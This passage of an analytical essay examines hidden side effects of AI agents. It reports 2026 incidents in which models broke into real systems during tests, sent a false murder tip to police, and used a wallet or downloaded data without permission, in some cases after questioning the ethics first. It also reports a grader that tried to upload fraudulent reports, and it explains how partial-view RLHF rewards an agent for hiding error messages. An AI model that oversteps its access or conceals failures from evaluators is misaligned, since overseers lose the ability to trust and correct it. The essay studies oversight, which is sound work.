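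The 15.2% figure also depends on the mix of tasks. More than a fifth of the tasks are ambiguous, and if only 5% were, the same error rates would give a figure of about 10%. Ordinary office work would presumably produce even fewer unauthorised writes, because most of it contains no trap.

Even so, the benchmark picks up differences that a test of results alone would miss. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. All the agents had instructions to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. When the possible targets belonged to a linked series or thread, the agents acted without asking 76.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% when the target stood alone. The method of counting is still current, but the rates may be out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have since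 released newer models.

SABENCH checks whether an agent's writes were authorised but doesn't measure how much harm they did. About half of the runs with unauthorised writes affected something visible outside the workspace, but this is at best a rough guide to severity. The program also ignores actions that only read information, so an agent that opened a colleague's medical file and changed nothing would pass.

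At the plant, the check's result depends on how the manager worded the permission. If the authorised set contains only "have the load hauled away", the check flags the first pour on the day it happens, whereas testing the well for harm would find nothing for another year. But if the manager authorised the agent to "empty the tank", the pour is within bounds and the check won't reveal any harm to the aquifer.

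### Actions that look harmless alone

An agent may have permission for an action and still break a rule because of what it did earlier. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketing agent that copies a draft campaign to an outside platform. This is routine unless the draft contains internal pricing information. A reviewer who checks only the last step may be unable to tell whether it does.

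The benchmark therefore pairs workflows that end in the same action, one harmless and one that breaches a company policy. The two may differ in what material the agent has accumulated, where that material is going, whether an approval is missing, or whether the work has gradually drifted from what the user wanted.

Cong and colleagues compared two ways of detecting 100 such violations. A language model given only the final action and the company's policies caught 9% of them. The same model caught 96% when it also received the earlier steps and the relevant business records, and worked out what the draft contained, who had approved it, and how sensitive the information was before judging the action. With the second method, it also correctly passed 94% of the harmless twins, so it wasn't just flagging everything.

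The gap between 9% and 96% is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers kept a case only if the reconstructed state revealed the violation and no single action did. The figures don't measure how common such violations are in practice, but they do show that a cheap model can reconstruct the state. The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, and four other models gave similar results.

A more useful finding for auditors is that possessing the complete log isn't enough. The researchers tried several existing kinds of guardrail and measured how many violations each left in place:

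| Guardrail | Violations left when the action itself reveals the risk | Violations left when only the wider state reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 92% | 100% |
| Rules applied to each step | 76% | 100% |
| Rules applied to the whole history | 50% | 92% |
| Language model that judges the action | 25% | 67% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the history | 17% | 39% |

The rules applied to the whole history missed nearly all the violations that depended on the state, even though every earlier step was available, so a person or program has to put the steps together.

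Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent at a real online retailer. The agent did well on the usual measures. It completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% of workflows had an outcome that broke a policy. After reconstructing the state, the auditor found that 61% of the risky workflows still contained an unresolved violation. The researchers replayed the flagged actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy where they could do no damage, and counted only those that would have broken a policy. Many of these violations were still potential, such as an unsent draft containing restricted information, so the audit came early enough to be useful. It added 0.43 seconds to a typical action and cost about $2,800 per million actions.

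The auditor can reconstruct only what the log and the supplied records support. An entry such as "emptied tank into old drain" is the same whether the drain leads to a sealed pit or to the aquifer. The building plans would show which, but if someone threw them out in 1985, the auditor cannot work out from the log where the drain leads.

### What turned up in old test logs

In 2026, AI companies ran large-scale searches of their own test logs and found incidents that were months old. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real computer systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

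The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The people running the tests thought so too, so they did not realise that outside organisations were being harmed. Better information might not have prevented the harm. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still went ahead.

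Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet and identified three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. In August, staff came across that set and found a fourth incident in it, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

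Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18 is the most detailed example of how a side effect stays hidden in a log. The test instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting "anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description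 of a suspect.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Anthropic had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with the cybersecurity tests and leaving supposedly lower-risk ones until last. It found the transcript on September 28, 72 days after the tip was sent, and shut down the test that day. It told the police on October 7, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms. Anthropic said it notified them as soon as it had completed its technical review. The police, who heard 81 days after the tip, called the delay unacceptable.

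This delay happened because nobody had yet read the transcript, not because the harm was slow to appear. The full text of the tip was in Anthropic's log from the first night, and anyone who read it would have seen the problem at once. The well at the plant, by contrast, takes a year to show contamination however hard people look.

A closed-world check, which allows only the writes on a list, might have caught the tip immediately, because the list would have had to mention police forms before Claude could submit one. The instructions instead listed what Claude must not do, which allowed anything the list left out, including a false witness statement. A list of permitted writes is awkward to draw up when the task is to invent tasks for random websites, but a rule against changing anything on a live site would have been short enough.

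Clear instructions don't always help, either. In a related test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude sometimes submitted the form by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown also relays press accounts that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. None was processed. The agents sent the August applications while the Philadelphia tip was still unread in the logs. An earlier review might have prompted Anthropic to stop live form-filling before those applications were sent.

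OpenAI has a similar backlog. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page. Most happened in May or June and were discovered or disclosed months later. The four added in mid-October all took place in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Who was affected |
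|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered a real system during a security test | January | August | An outside organisation |
| An OpenAI model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data without permission | June | Months later; public in October | A government website |
| An OpenAI model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | June 26 | September | The wallet's owner |
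| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip | July 18 | September 28 | Philadelphia police |
| Claude models sent 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | Public in October | US State Department |

In the hospital and wallet cases, the logs included the reasoning OpenAI's models wrote down as they worked, as well as their actions. In both cases, the models questioned whether their actions were ethical before going ahead. A reviewer with these notes can tell whether a model overlooked a restriction or noticed it and found reasons to ignore it. The notes don't prove what drove the model, but they are evidence that the police, the website and the wallet's owner don't have.

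Automated reviewers sometimes failed. The program that graded the hospital task marked some responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised download. On October 6, another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. Such graders often help train the agents they judge. A later section covers what agents learn from a reviewer that sees only part of what they do.

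### Estimating what the searches missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many incidents exist:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ is the number the first search found, n₂ the number the second found, and m the number both found. Anthropic's first scan found three break-ins, and the wider one found four, including the same three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean none is left to find.

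This is reassuring only if the two searches were independent, and they weren't. Both examined transcripts, and in the wider search Claude read only the 1.9% that the automatic scan had passed on. If there were ten more break-ins whose transcripts contained no recognisable sign of internet access, both searches would probably have missed them, and the formula would still give four. A very different method, such as asking outside organisations to check their own server logs, would make a better second search.

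The delays in the table are also a poor guide to delays in general, because the table includes only incidents that someone has found. If ten incidents happened in January, and five took three months to find and the other five took two years, the known cases in December would have an average delay of three months, while the true average would be 13.5 months. Some incidents from early 2026 may surface in 2027 and raise the average delay in the record, even if the companies have become faster at finding new ones. Estimating how often rare harms occur requires larger samples than these, as a later section explains.

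The companies have used what they found to move some checks earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models that aggressively probe or try to leave a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Forlini reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. Anthropic has also turned off live access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Removing internet access is probably the most dependable of these changes, because it prevents an agent from sending a false tip whether or not monitoring would have caught it, but it isn't an option for agents whose job is to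 use the internet.

### Letting outsiders look

A company that audits itself chooses which logs to read first and when to stop, and it bears any embarrassment from what it finds. An outside auditor can ask different questions, and preparing material for one sometimes reveals problems before the auditor has read anything. Anthropic thought its set of transcripts was complete until August, when it had to assemble a full set to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found the ones it had overlooked.

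How well outside auditors can find unobserved side effects depends partly on what they have access to. An auditor limited to cybersecurity tests would never have opened the transcript with the murder tip, because it came from a test of everyday web tasks. An auditor with access to all of the hundreds of millions of transcripts could look for it, but would still need a reason to.

Leaving details out of a public report has less effect on finding a harm than on what happens afterwards. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly because they asked and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency directly so that the agency could check its own records. Publishing the names might have led other people to report damage that neither Anthropic nor the organisations knew about, such as a delayed visa appointment.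 Secrecy is reasonable while a weakness remains open, but much harder to justify once the organisation has fixed it.

Outside testers can also cause the side effects they are supposed to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its account on August 4 and has since changed the practice. Because it reported how many runs it had examined, readers can calculate a rate of about 21% for this model in this exercise. They cannot do the same for OpenAI's 19 incidents,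 which were reported without a total number of runs.

### Effects that never enter a log

A transcript contains what the agent did and what the computer sent back, but usually not what happened next. Anthropic's log held every word of the murder tip, but the police's records were needed to establish that its impact was small, and Novaknown points out that this was because of a spam filter in Philadelphia. If a detective had followed up the tip and thrown away the notes, neither set of records would show the lost time.

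Searching transcripts also works only if the agent leaves them intact. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four break-ins. Logs are much less useful if the agent can edit them, so they need to be stored where it can't write.

Each incident in the table is a separate act with an identifiable target, and someone reading the right transcript could recognise it as wrong. This may reflect how the companies searched as much as how AI systems behave, because the companies were looking for unauthorised acts, and a diffuse side effect need not involve any. For example, if colonoscopy software erodes doctors' unaided skill, every transcript can still show the software marking a growth correctly with the doctor's full permission, while the evidence of any decline would be in the hospital's files.

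## Do impact penalties cover harms missing from the agent's model?

An impact penalty depends on the agent's forecasts, so it can cover only effects that the agent's model predicts, including those that no instrument records. An auditor, by contrast, can look for harms that nobody considered beforehand.

Suppose the plant agent's model includes the aquifer, and a fifth of its auxiliary goals need clean water. Each of those goals is worth 1 if the water is clean and 0 if it is contaminated. A pour has a 0.1 probability of contaminating the water, so it lowers the average value of the goals by

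0.1 × 1/5 × 1 = 0.02

Pouring saves 1 compared with hauling. If hauling affects none of the goals, the agent will haul once λ × 0.02 exceeds 1, so the weight λ has to be above 50. (A much smaller weight was enough in the earlier example with the bottling and the fence, because each goal there was worth 100.)

If the agent's model leaves out the aquifer, the agent expects to do equally well on every auxiliary goal whether or not it pours. The penalty is therefore zero, and it stays zero even if the designer raises λ from 50 to 5 million. Adding more goals doesn't help, because none of them can depend on an aquifer that the model doesn't contain.

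The penalty can make matters worse. Hauling ties up a lorry for a morning, and the model does include the lorry. If that changes the average value of the goals by 0.01, a weight of λ = 50 penalizes hauling by 0.5 and pouring by nothing. The agent then prefers the drain by 1.5 per load instead of 1. A cautious designer who raises λ will strengthen that preference.

### What a large weight does to harmless actions

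If the model includes both the aquifer and the lorry, the penalties for pouring and hauling differ by only 0.01, so λ has to be above 100. Here is what that weight would do to some other actions, with invented but plausible figures:

| Action | Average change in the goals' value | Penalty at λ = 50 | Penalty at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour a load | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| Haul a load | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
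| Replace a worn pump | 0.03 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Repaint the parking lines | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Replacing the pump harms nobody, but it makes many goals easier, which AUP also penalises. The repair therefore lowers the agent's reward more than the pour does. At λ = 100, hauling lowers the reward by 2 in total, including the fee, so the agent will leave the tank full unless an empty tank is worth more than 2.

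The same thing happened in the 2019 gridworlds, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, cutting off every auxiliary goal at once. Turner and colleagues explain that this made the agent's net reward for finishing 1 − λ, so it never finished when λ was above 1.

Overman and Bayati prove a general version of the calculation for the plant. Let B be the most the agent can gain by departing from a safe baseline action, and let κ be the smallest penalty on any action that causes a loss. Any weight of at least B ÷ κ prevents those losses. At the plant, with hauling as the baseline and no penalty for the lorry, this is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. The required weight grows without limit as κ approaches zero, and the theorem excludes κ = 0. Errors in the scores can shrink the margin by up to twice their total size. With a margin of 0.02, a total error of 0.005 could double the required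 weight, and an error of 0.01 would remove the guarantee.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberately hidden vulnerability. Ten copies of a weaker model scored the patches. With no penalty, 55% of the chosen patches were vulnerable and 29% solved the issue. With the penalty set to a target of 5%, 5.0% were vulnerable and 14.3% solved the issue. Always choosing the most minimal patch would have solved 12%. The penalty prevented most of the harm but also removed most of the benefit of the thorough patches, nearly half of which were harmless.

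The trade-off was milder in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, where the penalty nearly halved the share of risky favours that were harmful and lowered the overall rate of favours by only 7 percentage points. But that penalty used a measurement of the harm, and the plant has no such measurement.

### Goals about the world and goals about observations

An auxiliary goal can depend on the state of the world or on what the agent observes. In the gridworlds, each random goal scored every state. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post that describes a version of AUP, instead uses goals that score histories of actions and observations. SafeLife's auxiliary goal also depended on observations, which were images of the game.

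The difference matters even when the agent's model is perfect. Suppose the agent knows that a pour may contaminate the aquifer, but nothing it could ever do would get it a reading from there. A goal such as "the aquifer is clean" loses a tenth of its value when the agent pours. A goal about observations loses nothing, because its value depends only on how probable each future observation is under each plan:

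Q(h, a) = max over plans of Σₒ P(o | h, a, plan) × u(o)

Here h is the history so far, a is the next action, o is a possible sequence of later observations, and u(o) is the score the goal gives it. If contamination doesn't change the probability of any o under any plan, it can't change Q for any goal of this kind. The agent could be certain that it was poisoning the water and still incur no penalty.

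Q narrows this gap by assuming the best available plan, so a harm counts if the agent *could* observe it by making an effort, such as testing the well. Goals about observations can therefore cover a delayed harm if the agent will be able to see the result and its forecast extends that far. They miss harms the agent could not observe even with effort, including many that affect other people.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* acknowledges that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect its distant effects, and lists partially observable worlds as a setting still to be tried. Naiff and Goel later proposed studying impact measures in POMDPs with an imperfect model. But their suggested measure compares two sequences of observations, so it would also miss harms that don't change what the agent observes.

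Naiff and Goel also point out that an agent could reduce its penalty by changing its model instead of its behaviour. For example, an agent that stopped representing the aquifer could pour without a penalty. An agent that learned much more about the world might have the opposite problem, if its measure of impact no longer matched what people consider important.

### How far ahead the comparison looks

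The figure of 0.02 assumes that contamination ruins the water immediately and permanently, but the solvent takes months to seep down. In the 2019 gridworlds, the inaction rollouts extended nine steps ahead, and the two futures were compared at that point. Krakovna and colleagues object that a comparison at a single moment can miss anything that happens afterward.

AUP doesn't avoid this problem, even though the value of an auxiliary goal includes future rewards, because that value assumes the agent will do its best to achieve the goal. In week 9, the solvent is still in the soil, and an agent determined to have clean water could dig it out. The forecast therefore shows only a small loss, roughly the effort of digging. In reality nobody digs, because nobody knows the solvent is there, and by week 52 it's too late. Because the penalty assumes that harm will be repaired if it can be, it can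 be far too small for a harm that nobody will notice in time.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the two futures at every later step, with less weight on distant ones. For each source of value, such as an auxiliary goal, they calculate

rollout value = (1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ)

where V(sₜ₊ₖ) is the value k steps ahead if the agent does nothing in the meantime. If the pour lowers this value only from week 52 onwards, the penalty keeps a fraction γ⁵² of its full size. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, that is 59%, and λ has to be above 84 instead of 50. With a factor of 0.9, it is 0.4%, and λ has to be about 12,000.

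*Towards a New Impact Measure* uses a much longer forecast, possibly 100 years. It calculates one penalty from the present and another from the end of the agent's plan, and applies the larger. It also proposes setting the weight by measuring every impact in units of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. If a paperclip changes the average value of the goals by 0.00001, a pour has the impact of 2,000 paperclips, and an agent limited to 100 paperclips of impact won't pour, however much it saves. This is attractive because nobody has to know how bad contamination is. But neither the longer forecast nor the better unit helps if the agent's model doesn't include the aquifer.

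A forecast also requires an assumption about what the agent does next. Lindner and colleagues note that under the usual assumption of inaction, an agent can consider jumping but can't plan its landing. They suggest basing the forecast on the agent's actual policy instead. At the plant, that would mean forecasting a year of pours rather than one pour followed by a year of idleness.

Delay also weakens methods that adjust λ after observing losses. Overman and Bayati show that if losses are observed up to D rounds late, their bound on the average loss after n rounds rises by D ÷ n. With one load a week and a delay of 52 weeks, this adds 1 after the first year, so the bound permits the maximum loss every week. The extra term falls to 0.1 after ten years.

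### When every action changes a lot

Lindner and colleagues also describe a problem with fixing a missing variable by giving the agent a more complete model. Many real environments are so sensitive that even a small action eventually changes a great deal. If the penalty weight λ is large, an agent that can predict all those changes will do nothing. If λ is small enough for the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent serious harm. The problem grows as the agent's predictions improve, but making them less accurate would also make the agent less able to foresee harm.

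They distinguish typical actions, such as moving around, from unusual ones, such as firing a weapon. Blocking the unusual ones does little damage to an agent's usefulness. But the plant agent pours or hauls every week, so a penalty that blocks every action with large distant effects would leave it with a full tank.

A possible solution, which Lindner and colleagues take from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. Suppose the probability of rain on some day next year is 30% whether the lorry leaves at 8:00 or 8:05. Two independently simulated futures will disagree about the rain 42% of the time, so comparing them would make the five-minute delay look like it had a major effect on the weather. Comparing probabilities would show no effect on the rain, but would still detect that pouring raises the probability of contamination from 0 to 10%. This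 seems the right way to distinguish the delay from the pouring, provided the agent can't predict the exact weather a year ahead.

Size is a poor guide to harm even for effects the agent can predict well. In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized based on the mass of its waste. Suppose one reaction releases 10 kg of oxygen, and another makes the same amount of product but releases 2 kg of poison. The agent, whose model includes the waste but not its toxicity, will choose the second reaction at every positive λ.

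### An agent that learns its real goal late

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) explain when preserving options is worthwhile. They describe a "delayed specification game" between a human and an AI assistant. Both can see the complete state of the world, but only the human knows the true reward function. The assistant knows only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At a random time t, the human reveals the true function, and from then on the assistant pursues it as well as possible. The assistant must decide how to act before t.

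Their Theorem 2.7 divides the value of a policy into two parts:

value = (1 − γ) × E[Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)]

R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, and sᵢ is the state at step i. POWER(sₜ) is how well the assistant can expect to do from state sₜ onwards, averaged over the goals it might turn out to have. The first part is the reward it expects to earn before the correction, and the second is its ability to do well afterwards.

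If the human has the same probability p of revealing the goal at every step, one solution is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for lost options, weighted by p ÷ (1 − p). The weight is 1 when p = 1/2. If each step is a week and the human takes 52 weeks on average to reveal the goal, the weight is about 0.02, although the penalty applies every week. This is a more principled way to choose a weight than trial and error. But the theorem doesn't prove that AUP itself solves the game, and Turner and colleagues say that nobody has derived the existing penalties this way.

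The second part of the value is smaller the later the correction comes. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, γᵗ⁺¹ is 0.59 for a correction after one year and 0.005 for one after ten. As the expected time of correction goes to infinity, the value of preserving options vanishes, and the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward. Suppose a pour saves 1 today but lowers by 5 what the agent could achieve if someone later told it to supply drinking water. If that instruction is certain to come, hauling is better only if it comes within about three years.

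Preserving options helps only if someone later learns what was wrong, and with unobserved side effects that may never happen. In the game, the timing of the correction doesn't depend on what the assistant does. In practice, people often correct an agent because they have noticed damage. If nobody ever tests the well, nobody has a reason to change the agent's instructions. An agent whose average reward already includes clean water would still have a reason to haul, but that reason comes from what it believes people want and doesn't depend on a penalty for lost options.

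The game also assumes a fully observed world. The human's message lists a reward for every state. If the states don't include the condition of the aquifer, the human can't say that it matters.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two of the earlier gridworlds, the ones with the crate and the pacing person. They revealed the true goal at step 10 and compared AUP's score in the game with that of an agent without a penalty.

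| True goal | AUP's advantage with the crate | AUP's advantage with the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random goals | Higher score on 78%; median difference 10.27 | Higher score on 49%; median difference −0.03 |
| Finish the task without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

At the paper's discount factor, losing 2 at every step forever adds up to 500, so the advantages of 472 and 495 are roughly equal to the loss from one permanent side effect. AUP achieved them while giving up very little on the opposite goal, which is impressive for a method that was given neither goal. But the results for random goals are mixed. Turner and colleagues don't know why the person gridworld gave different results. One possible reason is that bumping into the person makes little difference to most random goals. Neither experiment involved a hidden variable, since the crate and the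 person were both part of the state.

### Could a visible change give the harm away?

Defenders of impact penalties can reply that a harm missing from the model may still come with changes that the model includes. Suppose wash water kills the grass around the drain, and this lowers the average value of the auxiliary goals by 0.02. A weight above 50 would then stop the agent from pouring, even though its model doesn't include aquifers. Many accidents cause several kinds of damage at once. An explosion, for instance, damages so many things that even a crude model will include some of them.

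AUP's success with only a few random goals gives this reply some indirect support, since it suggests that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. But those goals all depend on the same modelled world. SafeLife's green cells were not part of the agent's task reward, but they did appear in the images used to produce the auxiliary goal. When the researchers replaced the neural network that produced this goal with a random projection of the image, side effects fell by 48% in the task with spawners but only slightly in the other tasks. A link between modelled and unmodelled effects would need separate evidence, and it would not hold for a drain that leaves the yard spotless.

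A second reply is that the penalty doesn't have to come from the agent's own model. Overman and Bayati's overseers can be separate models with different information. In the software experiment, each one was given the proposed patch and a random sample of four files from the project. If just one overseer of the plant agent has the information that old drains often lead to groundwater, the penalty for pouring is no longer zero. Language models are trained on a lot of text about drains, so this is probably the more promising reply. It still fails if all the overseers lack the same fact, such as where this particular drain goes.

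A modified version of SafeLife could test whether penalizing visible changes also protects hidden things. Researchers would remove the green cells from everything the agent and its auxiliary goals receive, but still count them in the side-effect score. They would have to choose λ without looking at that score, and compare agents that earn similar task rewards. Under the game's ordinary rules, the hidden cells would still interact with visible ones, so if the defenders are right, AUP should protect some of them. If the researchers then broke every link between hidden and visible cells, the protection should disappear. They could also build levels in which the route that disturbs the fewest visible cells destroys the most hidden ones, as with the drain. In those levels, AUP should do more damage than an agent with no penalty, and raising λ should increase the damage.

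Researchers could run a similar test on language-model agents with ToolEmu, which *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes as replacing real tools with a language model that imitates them. That model could record effects in a log hidden from the agent and its overseers, and the researchers would open the log only after choosing the penalty.

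## Does training on a partial view move harm out of sight?

Training can push an agent towards unseen harm. Such harm can also arise by chance, as it may have at the plant, where the cheapest way to empty the tank happens to be the one whose effects nobody can see.

Suppose the plant has two drains that both lead to the aquifer. The agent learns by trial and error from the manager's ratings, which depend on the bill for haulage. Pouring is free, so the agent uses each drain about half the time. Then the manager fits a meter to one drain and deducts 5 for every load it records. Hauling still costs 1 and the other drain is still free, so the agent learns to pour everything there. Just as much reaches the aquifer as before, but the manager's meter now records nothing. The agent doesn't have to know what a meter is, because training strengthens whatever earns a higher rating.

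This suggests that changing what the overseer can see could show whether unseen harm comes from an incentive or an accident. If it were only an accident, the change would not affect where the harm occurs.

### Objectives that leave something out

Unseen harm can also grow even when no one penalises visible harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L attributes, such as how clean the water is or how much money is in the bank. People want more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The designer gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them (J < L), and the robot improves it as far as it can.

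Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

In their example, a video site cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the objective includes only the first two. If the site shifts resources evenly, the total first rises from 16 to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, as the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. The score the designers measure rises the whole way, from 2 to 14.1.

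The loss can be much larger than this. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually makes people as badly off as you like:

- For every level of utility, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

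Diminishing returns are one reason the first condition might hold. The more ad revenue the site has, the less another unit is worth compared with what is lost elsewhere to gain it.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a high enough minimum can prevent any loss. In one example, a world contains two equally valuable things, happiness x and beauty y, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although incomplete objectives can do damage under those functions too.

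Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute left out of the objective is above its minimum today and any world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the incomplete objective must eventually leave people worse off than they started. This is easier to apply to the plant, since the manager only has to ask whether any saving on haulage could make up for the worst possible water. But the manager still can't tell from it how soon the damage will come.

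None of this requires bad intentions. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the system can't observe people's true goal, so it can't see the gap between that goal and its own objective. The harm is a by-product of pursuing the savings, but anyone who knew what the objective left out could have predicted it.

### Two remedies and an older problem

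Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that holds constant every attribute its objective doesn't mention. Any gain in the objective is a real gain, because nothing else has changed. This is the ideal behind impact penalties, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to achieve when the unmentioned attributes are many and unknown.

They also consider updating the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because before the first update the robot could destroy much of something the objective omits for a tiny gain. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only when it uses the resources this frees. The human tells it to pursue the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and revises the list as the world changes. If the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates, people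 end up better off. Under some assumptions about diminishing returns, using both remedies together leads to the best achievable world.

But the human in this model sees the whole state of the world at every update. Neth objects that people use incomplete objectives because they can't measure everything. A more modest strategy is to stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving or worsening, but at the plant even that information comes 52 loads late.

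Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well, because rewarding those tasks draws workers' attention away from the rest.

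A fixed wage wouldn't help with an agent that learns only from reward, because the agent would have no reason to do anything. Two of their other suggestions carry over better. An employer can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the desired one, just as the plant could lock its drains. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others.

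### When people reward what they can see

Many language models learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's attempts at a task, a program learns to predict their choices by scoring attempts, and the model is then trained to get higher scores. Lang and colleagues examine what happens when people see only part of each attempt.

Let G(s) be the true value of an attempt s. The usual model of an evaluator who sees everything is

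P(prefers s to s′) = σ(β × (G(s) − G(s′)))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better attempt. With enough comparisons, a program can work out the difference in value between any two attempts, which is all it needs.

An evaluator with a partial view infers what happened from a log, so the comparisons depend on G_obs(s), the value the evaluator expects after seeing the log of attempt s. If training doesn't account for this, it will select the policy with the highest average G_obs instead of the highest average G.

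Lang and colleagues separate the evaluator's mistakes into two kinds:

- Overestimation error, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), is how much better the attempt looks than it is.
- Underestimation error, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), is how much worse it looks than it is.

For any policy, the average apparent value is therefore

J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

where J is the true average value and the bars denote averages. Suppose training selects a policy that is truly worse than the best one but looks at least as good. Its lower J must be offset by a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻ or both. This is Theorem 4.5, which assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Lang and colleagues call the first possibility deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better by increasing the evaluator's overestimate. The second is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to make a better impression.

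Their main example is the assistant that can hide an error message. It installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Compared with stopping after the driver, a failed attempt is worth −5. If the assistant also hides the error, nobody can fix it straight away, so the value falls by a further r. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and p is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure on seeing that log. With r = 1, the outcomes look like this:

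| Outcome | True value | Apparent value if p = 50% | Apparent value if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Fails and shows the error | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Fails and hides the error | −6 | −3 | −5.4 |

At 50% suspicion, hiding the error is the worst outcome but looks better to the evaluator than showing it, so training favours hiding. The two look equally bad when p × (5 + r) = 5, so training favours hiding unless the evaluator's suspicion, p, exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + r), which is 83% when r = 1. The threshold is lower for more serious concealment, falling to 25% when r = 15.

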